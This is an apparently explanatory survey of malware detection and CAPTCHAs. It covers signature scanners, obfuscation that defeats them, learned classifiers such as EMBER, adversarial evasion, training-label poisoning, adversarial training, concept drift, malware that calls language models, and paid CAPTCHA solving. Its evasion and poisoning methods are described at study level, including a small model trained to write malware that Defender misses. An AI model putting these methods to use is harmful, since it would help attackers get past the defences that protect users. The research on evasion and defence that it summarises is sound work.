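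Spinellis similarly argued that a scanner could flag every program containing his virus's copying routine, whatever the formula or the flag. The scanner would sometimes be wrong about whether a program was a true descendant, but it would be fast, and users would probably never notice the errors. The proofs do rule out some advertising claims. Chess and White said that researchers could dismiss, without detailed study, any claim to detect all viruses "known and unknown".

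Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses, and watching for actions that are rare in normal use. For example, the computer could raise an alarm if a program modifies many other programs in a short time. A virus writer who knows the threshold can stay below it, but the virus then spreads more slowly. Such a monitor does not need to predict what a program will do, because it waits until the program tries to do it. By then, some damage may already have happened.

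The practical problem was therefore to catch viruses that people actually encountered without flagging too many of the legitimate programs they used. The proofs are little help in judging how well a scanner does this, so researchers had to test the scanners.

### Testing scanners on disguised viruses

Certification laboratories in the early 2000s required scanners to detect every virus on the WildList, a regularly updated list of viruses known to be spreading. Scanners also had to detect at least 90% of viruses that existed only in collections. A scanner could pass by having a signature for each known virus, even if a small change to a virus would defeat its signature.

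In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) measured this weakness using eight Visual Basic viruses that Norton, Sophos and McAfee scanners all recognised. They produced between 31 and 5,592 altered versions of each virus by renaming variables, inserting useless instructions, reordering the code or encoding parts of it. The changes were meant to leave each virus just as harmful.

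Reordering and encoding caused far more misses than renaming or useless instructions. The results also depended on how much of the virus a scanner used as its signature. Each cell of the table lists the signature's length as a share of the virus, then the share of altered versions that the scanner missed.

| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 3%, missed 12% | 41%, missed 12% | 100%, missed 75% |
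| Melissa | 100%, missed 87% | 100%, missed 100% | 23%, missed 5% |
| Lucky2 | 6%, missed 85% | 100%, missed 100% | 22%, missed 53% |
| Yovp | 7%, missed 56% | 100%, missed 100% | 20%, missed 38% |

When the scanner used the whole virus as the signature, it missed at least 75% of the altered versions. Shorter signatures generally missed fewer, but they are more likely to match legitimate programs. The experiment did not measure false positives, but the researchers encountered one when antivirus software on one of their computers quarantined the draft of the paper after they had filled in a table of virus signatures.

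They had found those signatures using only the scanner's results. If they hid part of a virus and the scanner no longer detected it, the hidden part contained some of the signature. They could then hide smaller and smaller parts to locate it. In a virus of 1,000 lines, each line of the signature would take roughly ten rounds of halving to find. As with spam filters, an evader could learn a lot from a detector by testing it without limit.

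Eight viruses in one language are a small sample, and the researchers warned against using the results to rank the products. But other tests had similar results. In an earlier paper, *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* (2003), they had defeated three commercial scanners with very simple changes.

Researchers then tried to make detectors less sensitive to such changes. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005) proposed matching programs by what their instructions do rather than by the exact instructions. Such a detector can treat two different ways of doubling a number as the same.

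In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) looked for changes that would defeat these detectors too. They built a tool that replaces fixed numbers in a program, such as the location of the next instruction to run, with calculations that always produce the same number. In one version, the calculation tests a formula that has no solution, so the answer is always "no". A computer running the program gets this answer almost immediately, but a detector that only reads the code would have to prove that the formula has no solution, which is the hard problem in Spinellis's proof.

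They used the tool on three worms, which are malicious programs that spread across networks on their own. Four commercial scanners recognised all three originals. After the changes, Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three, and McAfee and AntiVir missed one each, so the scanners lost 8 of their 12 detections. McAfee and AntiVir had relied partly on bytes in the worms' data, which an attacker could also change. A more advanced research detector, which looked for programs that copy their own file, missed all three.

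The disguise had drawbacks, but they were unlikely to deter an attacker. The simpler version of the method more than tripled code size on average, and programs that did a lot of calculation took about 50% longer to run. The tool also broke some programs, although only 11 of 774 Linux applications crashed.

Defenders could treat heavy disguise as suspicious, but some legitimate companies disguise their code too, to protect it from competitors. Moser and colleagues therefore recommended watching programs as they run, when most of these disguises stop working. Their experiment shows that attackers had the advantage against scanners that only read stored code, but it did not test products that also monitored behaviour.

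### Half a million new files a day

Most criminals needed only a packer, which is simpler than a metamorphic virus. It compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine to restore it when it runs. Legitimate companies also use packers to make their software smaller or harder to copy. If the malware does not need to copy itself, its author can keep the packer on a private server and give each victim a different file. Antivirus analysts can then study the files but not the packer, whereas a polymorphic virus carries its mutation engine with it.

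Repackaging has helped produce huge numbers of new files. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reported an average of 500,000 malicious files a day, 7% more than the year before. CNews' *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов* (2026) reported an average of 522,000 for 2026. At that rate, Kaspersky's products find as many new malicious files in 28 minutes as there were known DOS viruses in 1996.

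The comparison exaggerates the growth in distinct threats, because one virus in the 1996 count could have billions of forms, while each repackaged file now counts separately. Totals also depend on what a company includes. The *Malware* page of the testing institute AV-TEST gives a figure of over 450,000 a day, which includes potentially unwanted applications as well as malware. The page already gave that figure in July 2022, so the figure is little use for measuring recent growth.

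Even so, analysts cannot examine each file by hand. Kaspersky's figure is about six files a second, and at ten minutes per file the company would need nearly 11,000 analysts working eight hours a day. AV-TEST adds that many samples are active only briefly, so a signature for one exact file may reach customers after criminals have stopped using it.

Antivirus companies therefore automated more of the work, partly by training classifiers on labelled files, and relied less on exact matches. One alternative is file reputation, which resembles how email providers judge senders. The antivirus program calculates a file's fingerprint and checks the company's server to see how many other customers have the file and when it first appeared. A popular web browser may be on millions of computers, while newly repackaged malware may be on only one. Repackaging defeats an exact signature, but it also leaves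 the file without a history. New software from a small developer has no history either, so a strict reputation system will produce false positives.

Behaviour is also harder to change than stored code. If a program starts encrypting hundreds of a user's documents, a monitor can stop it no matter how its author packed the file. Backup and encryption software may behave similarly, so the monitor needs a threshold or a list of trusted programs.

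Modern products combine these methods and can do very well in tests. AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026) reports that 12 products blocked an average of 100% of 334 malware samples. They stopped 84% at the web layer, before the malware could run, and only 2% after it had started, so behaviour monitoring was mostly a last resort. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026) warns that more attacks now misuse legitimate parts of Windows, which can delay detection until the malware is running.

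The perfect average shows that products can stop malware that testers have already found in circulation. It is weaker evidence that they can stop new malware that an attacker has checked against them before releasing it. The collection by Joyce and colleagues includes files that every product missed at first, so such gaps exist, but it doesn't show how often users encounter them.

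## Malware classifiers that learn from examples

An antivirus company can write a signature only for malware it has already seen. In 2001, eight to ten new malicious programs appeared every day, and scanners missed most of them until an analyst had written a signature. In *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables*, Schultz, Eskin and colleagues (2001) instead trained a program on old malware, hoping that new malware would resemble it.

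"Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables" (2001) describes a classifier trained on part of a collection of 3,265 malicious programs and 1,001 clean ones, then tested on the rest. It caught 97.76% of the malware in the test, more than twice as much as a signature scanner the researchers built from the same training files. They could not compare it with a commercial scanner because one had supplied the labels, so it already detected every malicious program in the collection.

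### What the classifier reads

A classifier of this kind examines a file without running it. Schultz and colleagues looked at the Windows functions a program calls, the readable text inside it and its byte sequences. The functions hint at what a program can do. If it calls none of Windows' networking functions, it probably doesn't use the network. Byte sequences carry more information because they include the program's own instructions. Readable text is weaker evidence because malware authors can easily change it.

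*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) released data on 1.1 million Windows files so that researchers could compare their classifiers. It describes each file by 2,351 numbers. Some come from the header, which tells Windows how to load the program. Others count how often each byte value occurs or measure how random each part of the file looks. Packed code looks more random than ordinary code, so the measures of randomness can help reveal it. Other numbers represent the names of functions the file imports. There are too many names to give each its own number, so a formula assigns each name to one of 1,024 slots, and unrelated names sometimes share a slot.

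The EMBER classifier consists of 100 small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers, such as whether the file imports more than 50 functions, and then raises or lowers the file's score. Training builds the trees one at a time and fits each new one to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

With its threshold at 0.871, the classifier caught about 93% of the malware in the test and flagged fewer than 0.1% of the clean files. With a lower threshold, it caught 98.2% of the malware and flagged under 1% of the clean files. MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, did slightly worse. It had over 100 times as many adjustable values and took ten days to train. The tree-based classifier took three hours to train, after 20 hours spent preparing the features.

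The test files were fairly easy, because Anderson and Roth counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it. Results also depend on the clean files used in training. When they ran an older classifier from Adobe on the same test, it wrongly flagged 53% of the clean files. Most of the clean files in its training data had come with Windows, so it may have learned to recognise parts of Windows instead of malware. Schultz and colleagues took most of their clean programs from one new installation of Windows 98 and Office 97, which raises the same doubt about their 97.76% result.

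False positives were also a problem for early classifiers. *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild* describes a test on 291 malicious programs discovered after the researchers gathered their original collection. The classifier caught 98% of them when the researchers allowed a false positive rate of 5%. At that rate, a company scanning a million clean files would get 50,000 false alarms.

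Results on the 2024 version of EMBER depend heavily on which malware is in the test. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on a year of files and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. They measured the share of alarms that were real, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. This average was 0.997 on the whole test and 0.90 on malware from 75 families (groups of malicious programs with a common origin) that had not appeared in the training data. It fell to 0.57 on malware that every antivirus product had missed at first.

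Malware was much rarer in the tests on new families and missed files than in the main test, and that alone lowers this score. But it was rarest in the test on new families, so rarity cannot explain why the classifier did worst on the missed files. Its training labels came from antivirus products, so it may have learned to miss some of the same kinds of malware that they miss.

### Changing a program without breaking it

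A malware author who wants to fool a classifier has to keep the program working. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, compare this with altering an image. A fraudster who changes a bank's logo to fool a spam detector must keep the change small, or the recipient will notice. Users don't look at a program's bytes, so a malware author can change as many as they like as long as the program still works.

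Adding material to a malicious program is usually easier than removing it. A program can carry unused data without changing what it does, but it fails if it loses a function it needs. Taking such functions out safely requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have. An attacker also can't work out an innocent-looking list of numbers and convert it back into a program, because there may be no working program that matches it. Most attack tools therefore alter real files and check whether the classifier still flags them.

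In 2019 two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber got malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a learned classifier, by adding text from a popular video game. They had found that the product was strongly biased towards the game. According to SC Media, Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false positives. Once the text was added, the product accepted all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger set of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

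Cylance disputed the researchers' description of the bypass as universal and found a success rate of 50% in its own tests. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, judged that an attacker would need little effort at either success rate. The bypass resembles good-word attacks on spam filters, in which one list of words could work on every account that shared a filter.

In the same year, the security firm Endgame and its partners held a public contest in which entrants had to alter 50 malicious files to get past three published classifiers without changing how the files behaved. The winner, William Fleshman, got all 50 past all three. Entrants had full access to the classifiers, which a criminal attacking a commercial product usually lacks.

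Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, automated the process on a large scale. They ran five attack tools on two collections of Windows malware and kept the best version of each file, 77,943 in all. They judged the results mainly by the 2018 EMBER classifier. In the collection sorted by family, the classifier had detected 18,750 of the original files, and 98.35% of these evaded it once altered. In the collection sorted by type, such as spyware or trojan, it had detected 25,204, and 92.20% of these evaded it once altered. The rate across both collections was about 95%.

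These figures probably overstate the danger. The 2018 classifier detected only 42% of the unaltered malware in the family collection and 73% in the type collection. Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered programs still worked, and such tools sometimes break them. The EMBER2024 classifier detected 97.6% of the unaltered family collection, and the tools were much less successful at getting altered files past it. Most of the ten leading antivirus products in the study also resisted the attacks, though some other products missed many altered files.

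An attack that exploits one classifier's weaknesses may fail against another. AMG, a tool designed to keep altered programs working, got 54% of files past EMBER in its developers' tests but only about 2% past commercial products on average. When it chose its changes at random, about 12% got past the commercial products.

Attackers can succeed much more often when they get feedback from the product itself. Another tool, MalwareTotal, had reported success rates of 93% and 99% against two commercial products that it attacked directly. An antivirus company may therefore gain more from making its product hard for attackers to test against than from slightly improving its classifier.

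### Wrong labels in the training data

Experts need a long time to examine a file by hand, so researchers often take their labels from existing antivirus products. If an altered malicious program fools those products, it may enter the training data labeled as clean, and the classifier then learns that such files are safe. This differs from the dictionary attack on spam filters, which worked even though the attack messages were labeled correctly.

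To measure the effect, Košťál and Jureček trained new classifiers, replacing part of the training data with altered malware and varying how much of it was mislabeled. With no altered malware in the training data, 26.1% of the altered test files got past the classifier for the family collection. When altered files made up 0.5% of the training data and were all mislabeled, 92.8% of the altered test files got past it.

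The classifier's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at about 0.996, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem. A fixed set of known attacks, like the one Bursztein recommends for checking spam filters, would have revealed it only if the set included files altered this way.

The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% may not be typical. The family collection contained many similar files, and the classifier trained on it caught only 28% of the malware in the type collection. When Košťál and Jureček trained on the more varied type collection, 72.9% of altered files got past the classifier even without poisoning, so poisoning had less room to increase that share.

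The same altered files made the classifier stronger when they were labeled correctly. With the family collection, retraining generally reduced evasion if no more than 10% of the altered files were mislabeled and increased it if at least 20% were. With the type collection, retraining still helped when 20% were mislabeled. A company that retrains on altered malware therefore needs to label most of it correctly, but not all.

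### What robustness costs in accuracy

Retraining on correctly labelled altered files is adversarial training, the defence that restored the spam filters in Lowd and Meek's experiment. Gimenez and colleagues compared it with other defences for Windows malware, training each on the same 1,033 altered files. The researchers then ran eight automatic attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious files that the classifier had detected. In the table, a file counts as protected only if every attack on it failed.

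They measured ordinary accuracy by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The random forest in the table is a set of decision trees that vote.

| Classifier and defence | AUC | Files protected |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no defence | 96.2% | 81% |
| Random forest, adversarial training | 97.6% | About 95% |
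| Random forest, only features that the known attacks never lower | 95.2% | 100% |
| Neural network, no defence | 91.6% | 82% |
| Neural network, ERDALT | 93.0% | 96% |
| Neural network, ERDALT and adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |

Adversarial training did not reduce AUC. But AUC covers every threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be useful. A defence could leave AUC unchanged and still catch less malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

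Adversarial training also gives no guarantee against attacks that were not in the training data. To get a guarantee, Gimenez and colleagues used the fact that attackers can add material more easily than they can remove it. Suppose every feature counts something an attacker can increase but not reduce, such as the number of imported functions, and the classifier never lowers a file's score when a count rises. A file that the classifier flags will then stay flagged however much the attacker adds. Adding text from a video game could not have helped malware evade such a classifier.

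The drawback is that the classifier can't treat the presence of anything in a file as a sign that the file is harmless. Gimenez and colleagues built a neural network of this kind using 40 hand-chosen features. None of the attacks succeeded, but its AUC was only 69.0%. An ordinary neural network with the same features had an AUC of 89.9%, and no attacks succeeded against it either, so in this test the guarantee lowered AUC by 21 percentage points without stopping any more attacks. They preferred a random forest with the 40 features, which had an AUC of 94.6% and protected 98.5% of files.

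They also proved that any detector that withstands a given set of changes is equivalent to a classifier whose score never falls, provided its features are transformed in the right way. Finding that transformation is difficult, and their ERDALT system tries to learn it from examples of attacks. For instance, an attacker might replace one Windows function with another that does the same thing. This lowers the count for the original function and raises the count for its replacement, but the sum stays the same, so ERDALT can use the sum as a feature.

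ERDALT made the neural network more accurate and more robust, but a random forest with adversarial training was about as robust and had a higher AUC. Combining ERDALT with adversarial training stopped every attack but reduced AUC to 85.5%.

Such a guarantee applies only to the changes the defender has thought of. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent attacks have defeated features based on function calls, which the designers of many leading defences had assumed to be robust. Li and colleagues similarly concluded that good defences are hard to design partly because defenders need to know which changes attackers can make.

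### Attacking the retrained classifier again

Once a company has retrained its classifier, attackers can start looking for weaknesses in the new version. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, describe this as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Let *θ* stand for the classifier's settings and *x* for a training file. The defender's problem is to

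choose *θ* to minimise the average error on *x* + *d*, where *d* is the change to *x* that is most likely to get it past the classifier with settings *θ*

In the inner problem, the attacker searches for the best change *d* to a malicious program. The change must keep the program working, and clean files stay as they are. Since the best *d* depends on the classifier's parameters *θ*, the defender has to consider how the attacker would respond to each possible classifier.

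To approximate the solution, Jurečková and colleagues trained a random forest, attacked it with an automatic tool, added the files that evaded it to the training data with the correct label, and retrained it. They repeated the attack and retraining until the attack found almost nothing new. The table shows the share of malware in each of three families that got past the classifier, and the classifier's accuracy on unaltered files.

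| Family | Evasion, no defence | Evasion, one retraining | Evasion, repeated retraining | Accuracy on unaltered files, no defence | Accuracy on unaltered files, repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 90% | 98% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% | 98% | 100% |

Retraining the classifier once protected well against Mokes but hardly helped against DCRat. For DCRat, the attack produced 155 new evasive files in each of three rounds and then no more. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall for any family.

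In Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, by contrast, the two sides never settled, because words that had stopped working for spammers later became useful again. Jurečková and colleagues kept the successful files from every earlier round in the training data, which may be why old tricks did not start working again.

The results come from very small tests. Each family had only 500 files, half of them clean, and the test set probably included about 50 malicious files, judging by percentages such as 1.89%, which is one file out of 53. The average of 3,118 attempts needed to evade the final Strab classifier would then come from a single success. Even if none of 50 files gets through, the true evasion rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

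Each classifier also had to recognise only one malware family. Jurečková and colleagues used the same attack tool for training and testing, so a different tool might still evade detection. Similarly, Li and colleagues say that adversarial training in general depends on how well the defender can identify the most powerful attack.

### Old classifiers and new malware

Companies would have to retrain their classifiers because of drift even if nobody tried to evade them. Tests that mix files from different years hide the effect of drift, because the classifier trains on close relatives of the test malware, including some that appeared after it.

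The original TESSERACT study, by Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), set three rules for a fair test. The training files must be older than the test files, the malicious and clean files in each test must come from the same period, and the share of malware must be realistic. If the clean files were all older than the malicious ones, a classifier could do well just by recognising old software. In the newer version of the study, Drebin scored much lower on apps from later years, which shows how much the first rule matters.

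The problem persisted in 2025. Only one of the 16 representative malware detection systems that He and colleagues list took time into account when preparing its data.

An old classifier may also be easier to fool. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested this on seven types of classifier, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained each classifier on apps from one year, tested it on apps from later years, and then altered the test data to try to fool it. Accuracy on the altered data tended to fall as the gap between training and testing grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss of accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.76, where 1 means that a longer gap always went with a larger loss.

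Some of this loss would have happened without an attack, because the classifiers also became less accurate on unaltered apps. But in several set-ups, accuracy fell faster on altered data, especially for classifiers trained on the earliest years. An evasion test on a newly trained classifier may therefore underestimate how vulnerable the classifier will be a few years later.

Retraining on all the data available up to each year reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. The researchers suggest that very old apps may have made it harder for the classifier to adapt to recent ones.

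The attacks were fairly weak. The researchers changed the lists of numbers that describe apps without checking that a working app could produce the new numbers, and they designed the changes to fool a simpler model. About 20% of the attacks changed a correct verdict when the numbers described an app's permissions and similar declared features, but under 1% did when the numbers described the app's behavior while running. One of the two attack methods never changed a verdict because rounding its results to valid values removed most of the changes, so its failure isn't evidence that the classifiers were robust.

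Monitoring for drift might also help catch evasion. He and colleagues found that methods designed to detect files unlike the training data also identified a large share of altered malware. An attacker could try to avoid this by making malware more closely resemble typical clean files, but that leaves the attacker fewer changes to choose from.

### Malware that uses language models

Some malware now uses language models while it runs. In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus products would be less likely to recognise it. Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Another program, PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian military hackers had used in Ukraine, got the commands it ran from a language model.

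Malware that rewrites itself is not new, and security products that monitor a program's behavior can still stop a rewritten version. Malware that relies on an outside model also has to contact it over the internet, so defenders can look for that traffic and the model's provider can cut off access.

Attackers can also use a language model to prepare malware before sending it to anyone. In 2025 the security firm Outflank trained a small model by rewarding it for writing malware that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a widely used commercial product, did not detect. The model succeeded about 8% of the time. An attacker who can test in private needs only one success, which at that rate would take about 12 attempts on average. Access to feedback was again important, because the model learned from the product's own verdicts.

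### One classifier and a whole product

A single classifier that reads stored files is at a disadvantage against anyone who can test files on it. Automatic tools evaded the 2018 EMBER classifier with about 95% of the malware it had previously detected, and researchers have mostly tested the best defences against the kinds of attack they were trained on. Defenders can make evasion harder by retraining often and limiting how many files an outsider can test, but neither measure protects an old classifier that anyone can download.

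A complete antivirus product is harder to beat because it also uses signatures, file reputation and behaviour monitoring. The leading products' resistance to Košťál and Jureček's altered files is good evidence of this, and may understate it, since the versions tested could have lacked some of the protection that customers get. The perfect average in AVLab's January test suggests that defenders are ahead against widely distributed malware. The results for MalwareTotal and Outflank's model suggest that defenders are less secure against an attacker who prepares a file for one product.

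Many intruders avoid malware detectors by not using malware. They log in with stolen passwords or misuse administration tools already on the victim's computers. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2024 involved no malware, up from 40% in 2019. These figures come from one company's customers, and a rising share of malware-free attacks does not mean that there is less malware. But the change is consistent with antivirus products having made malware harder to use successfully.

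A file classifier has nothing to examine in such an attack. Defenders have to look for unusual logins and commands instead, and nearly all of those come from employees doing their jobs. So even with a low false positive rate, most alarms can be false, as Axelsson found for intrusion detectors in 1999.

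## Distorted-text CAPTCHAs and the market for human solvers

To run a text CAPTCHA, a website's software picks some letters, distorts a picture of them and checks what the visitor types. This reverses the usual roles, since the website, as defender, produces the new examples and the attacker has to recognise them.

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied the business of solving these puzzles in *Re: CAPTCHAs* and argued that this reversal favours the defender. They judged that careful websites had largely defeated solving software, but not people paid to type the answers. By 2018, software could read many text CAPTCHAs about as well as people could.

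### Either the test works or someone solves a hard problem

In 1999 the website Slashdot held a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT replied with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000.

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, gave the poll as an example of why a website might need to know whether a visitor is human. CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". "Public" means that anyone can read the code that makes the puzzles, and only the random choices behind each puzzle are secret.

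Their definition requires that most people pass the test with a probability above some high value *β*. It also requires that any program that passes with a probability above a lower value *η* can be used to solve an AI problem that researchers agree is hard. Cryptographers reason the same way when they show that breaking a code would require factoring a huge number. Von Ahn and colleagues called the result for CAPTCHAs a "win-win situation", because either the CAPTCHA keeps programs out or someone has made progress on a useful problem such as reading distorted text.

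They accepted that nobody can prove such a test secure, and that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. Until then, a website could amplify any difference between people's and programs' success rates by setting several puzzles. Suppose people solve 90% of puzzles and the best program solves 10%. If the website sets five puzzles and requires three correct answers, people pass 99% of the time and the program passes 0.9% of the time. The number of puzzles needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between the two success rates, so halving the gap takes about four times as many. Few visitors would tolerate so many puzzles, so in practice the gap has to be wide.

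The argument does not cover attackers who get past the test without solving the hard problem, for example by exploiting a shortcut in the puzzles or paying someone to type the answers.

### From reading letters to separating them

Yahoo's early CAPTCHA, EZ-Gimpy, showed one distorted English word on a cluttered background. Mori and Malik (2003), in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, tried two programs on 191 of these puzzles. The first looked for likely letters, joined them into possible words and discarded any that were not in the puzzle's dictionary, and it solved 158. The second compared the picture with whole words and solved 176, or 92%. The dictionary contained only 561 words, which made the task easier for both programs.

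A harder version called Gimpy overlaid ten words in pairs and required the visitor to name any three. Mori and Malik's second program passed 33% of the time in a test of only 24 puzzles. They reasoned that even this rate made Gimpy useless against bots, which can try thousands of times.

The following year, *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla and Simard, 2004) found that most tests on the market only required recognising characters, which machine learning could easily do. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) then compared a neural network with 44 employees of a large software company at identifying single letters and digits that were warped or covered with lines. In all seven experiments, the network did at least as well as the people. On characters with strongly rippled edges,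 people did poorly but the network still got more than 99.5% right.

The network had an advantage because it had trained on 90,000 characters with the same kinds of distortion, but an attacker can train a program in the same way, so the comparison was fair for judging security. Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that recognising characters added little to a CAPTCHA's strength. Segmentation, which means finding where each character begins and ends, remained hard for software.

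Most solving programs first cut the picture into letters and then read each piece, so a wrong cut usually led to a wrong answer. Designers therefore made letters harder to separate by drawing lines through them or pushing them together until they overlapped. An "r" that touches an "n", for example, looks much like an "m". *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) describes how attackers designed a cutting method by hand for one website's distortion, and the website then patched the weakness or switched to another distortion.

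### Why software did not pay in 2010

A website could make a solver worthless by changing its puzzles, so attackers had to earn back the solver's cost quickly. Motoyama and colleagues studied two solvers to see whether attackers could do this. Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on forums, targeted weak puzzles that rarely changed. It solved all but one of the types it supported with 100% accuracy, usually in a second or less. In October 2008 it could beat the standard puzzles of several major forum programs. Their developers responded with new puzzles, and by 2010 Xrumer could solve the standard puzzle of only one major forum program. Meanwhile, its author had connected it to services that employed people to solve the puzzles.

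The second solver targeted reCAPTCHA, which many websites used. *reCAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, describes how the service had visitors transcribe words from scanned books that text-recognition software had failed to read. Each puzzle paired such a word with one the service already had the answer to. The solver solved 30% of the puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75% to 90%. Less than six weeks after a blog reported that the solver existed, reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles again, and nobody had updated the solver to match.

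Low accuracy hurts an attacker even though each try costs almost nothing. Many forums blocked an IP address after five to seven failures. When an inaccurate solver was widely used, a website's overall share of correct answers also fell, so the owner knew to change the puzzles. Some websites kept replacement puzzles ready.

Motoyama and colleagues worked out how much use a solver would need before it became cheaper than hiring people. If *C* is the cost of developing it, *w* the price of one correct answer from a worker and *a* the solver's accuracy, then

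tries needed to break even = *C* / (*w* × *a*)

In one estimate, a software solver was assumed to cost $10,000 to develop, and human workers to charge $0.50 per thousand answers, or $0.0005 each. The solver must then produce 20 million correct answers to recover its development cost. That takes about 67 million tries at 30% accuracy, or 111 million at the 18% accuracy measured on the newer puzzles.

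The researchers estimated that the whole industry could solve about a million puzzles a day. On one website that handed out work to human solvers, 38% of the puzzles came from reCAPTCHA. If that share applied across the industry, a software solver that took over all the reCAPTCHA work would have needed about 52 days to break even. This rough estimate suggests that reCAPTCHA could change its puzzles before a new software solver had paid for itself. The owner of one solving service, who had experimented with software, told the researchers it was "a big waste of time."

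### A thousand answers for a dollar

A customer's software sent the CAPTCHA image to a solving service, which passed it to a worker and returned the answer within seconds. Wages fell quickly as services recruited in poorer countries. Workers could earn as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007, but about $1 by mid-2009 and as little as $0.50 in 2010. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand, depending on the service.

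For about five months, Motoyama and colleagues sent puzzles from 25 popular websites and reCAPTCHA to eight CAPTCHA-solving services. The median answer took 14 seconds, and all but one of the services got 86% to 89% of their answers right. Accuracy varied much more between types of puzzle. The median error rate was 5% for PayPal's puzzles and 57% for those of the Chinese video site Youku, perhaps because workers had rarely seen Youku's puzzles.

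To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent pictures that told them, in 14 languages, to enter the current time. Of the 1,583 replies that contained a recognisable time, 78% matched the time zone used in China. Pay was very low even for the 100 highest earners at one service, whose average monthly earnings fell from $106 at the start of December 2009 to $47 after the service cut its bonuses. To keep Westerners out, the same service required new customers to enter the Russian prime minister's name in Cyrillic.

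Workers could also adapt to new puzzles. Within six weeks of Microsoft introducing one based on photographs of cats and dogs, a service was offering to solve it at twice its normal price.

These services defeated CAPTCHAs without any progress in AI, a possibility that von Ahn and colleagues left out when they described two outcomes, both beneficial. The services also limited the protection a CAPTCHA could give. However hard a puzzle is for software, an attacker can pay a person to solve it, and the website can't make it much harder for that person without also making it harder for real visitors.

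Motoyama and colleagues therefore treated a CAPTCHA as a small charge on attackers. At $1 per thousand, solving one costs a tenth of a cent. Kanich and colleagues' study of the Storm botnet found that pharmacy spam earned roughly a thousandth of a cent per message, so a spammer who solved one CAPTCHA to open an email account would recover the cost after about 100 messages. If the provider closed the account sooner, the spammer would lose money. Motoyama and colleagues warned that this estimate relied on a single study of spam sent in a different way.

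Even if a CAPTCHA adds only a small cost for spammers, it may be enough to protect an obscure blog, where a spam comment earns almost nothing. On more valuable sites, a CAPTCHA lets the owner save expensive checks for suspicious cases. Google, for example, had begun to require confirmation by text message when several accounts came from one internet address. Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand on the underground market, then became hard to find at any price. This anecdotal evidence suggests that the text-message check did more than the CAPTCHA to limit the supply of accounts.

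### Cutting and reading in one step

Motoyama and colleagues had warned that a technological breakthrough could change their assessment of software solvers. A major weakness of existing solvers was that someone had to design a new method of cutting the image into letters for each kind of distortion. Bursztein and colleagues removed that step with a program that tried many cuts and chose between them based on its reading of the letters.

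Their program first marks every place where one letter might end and another begin. It keeps the pieces between these cuts that are about as wide as a letter, and scores each one by how closely it resembles letters from earlier examples. It then compares ways of dividing the whole picture and favours those whose pieces score well together. For example, a cut through the middle of an "m" might leave a convincing "r" but turn the rest of the word into unreadable fragments, whose low scores count against the cut.

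An early version tried every combination and could take nine hours on a 12-letter puzzle. The researchers then dropped unlikely cuts and considered two letters at a time, which reduced the average time to about six seconds on a laptop but slightly lowered accuracy. The program still had to learn each website's letters, but this took well under 1,000 labelled puzzles and required no change to the method.

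The most accurate version of the program tested on each type of puzzle solved 22.67% of reCAPTCHA's 2011 puzzles and 22.34% of its 2013 puzzles. For the 2013 puzzles from the Chinese search engine Baidu, the figure was 55.22%, and for Yahoo's it was 5.33%. The paper's abstract gives 33.34% for reCAPTCHA, but the main text and results table give the lower figures, which are probably right. Yahoo's puzzles were hard partly because they were long. A program that reads each letter correctly 69% of the time will get an eight-letter puzzle right only about 5% of the time.

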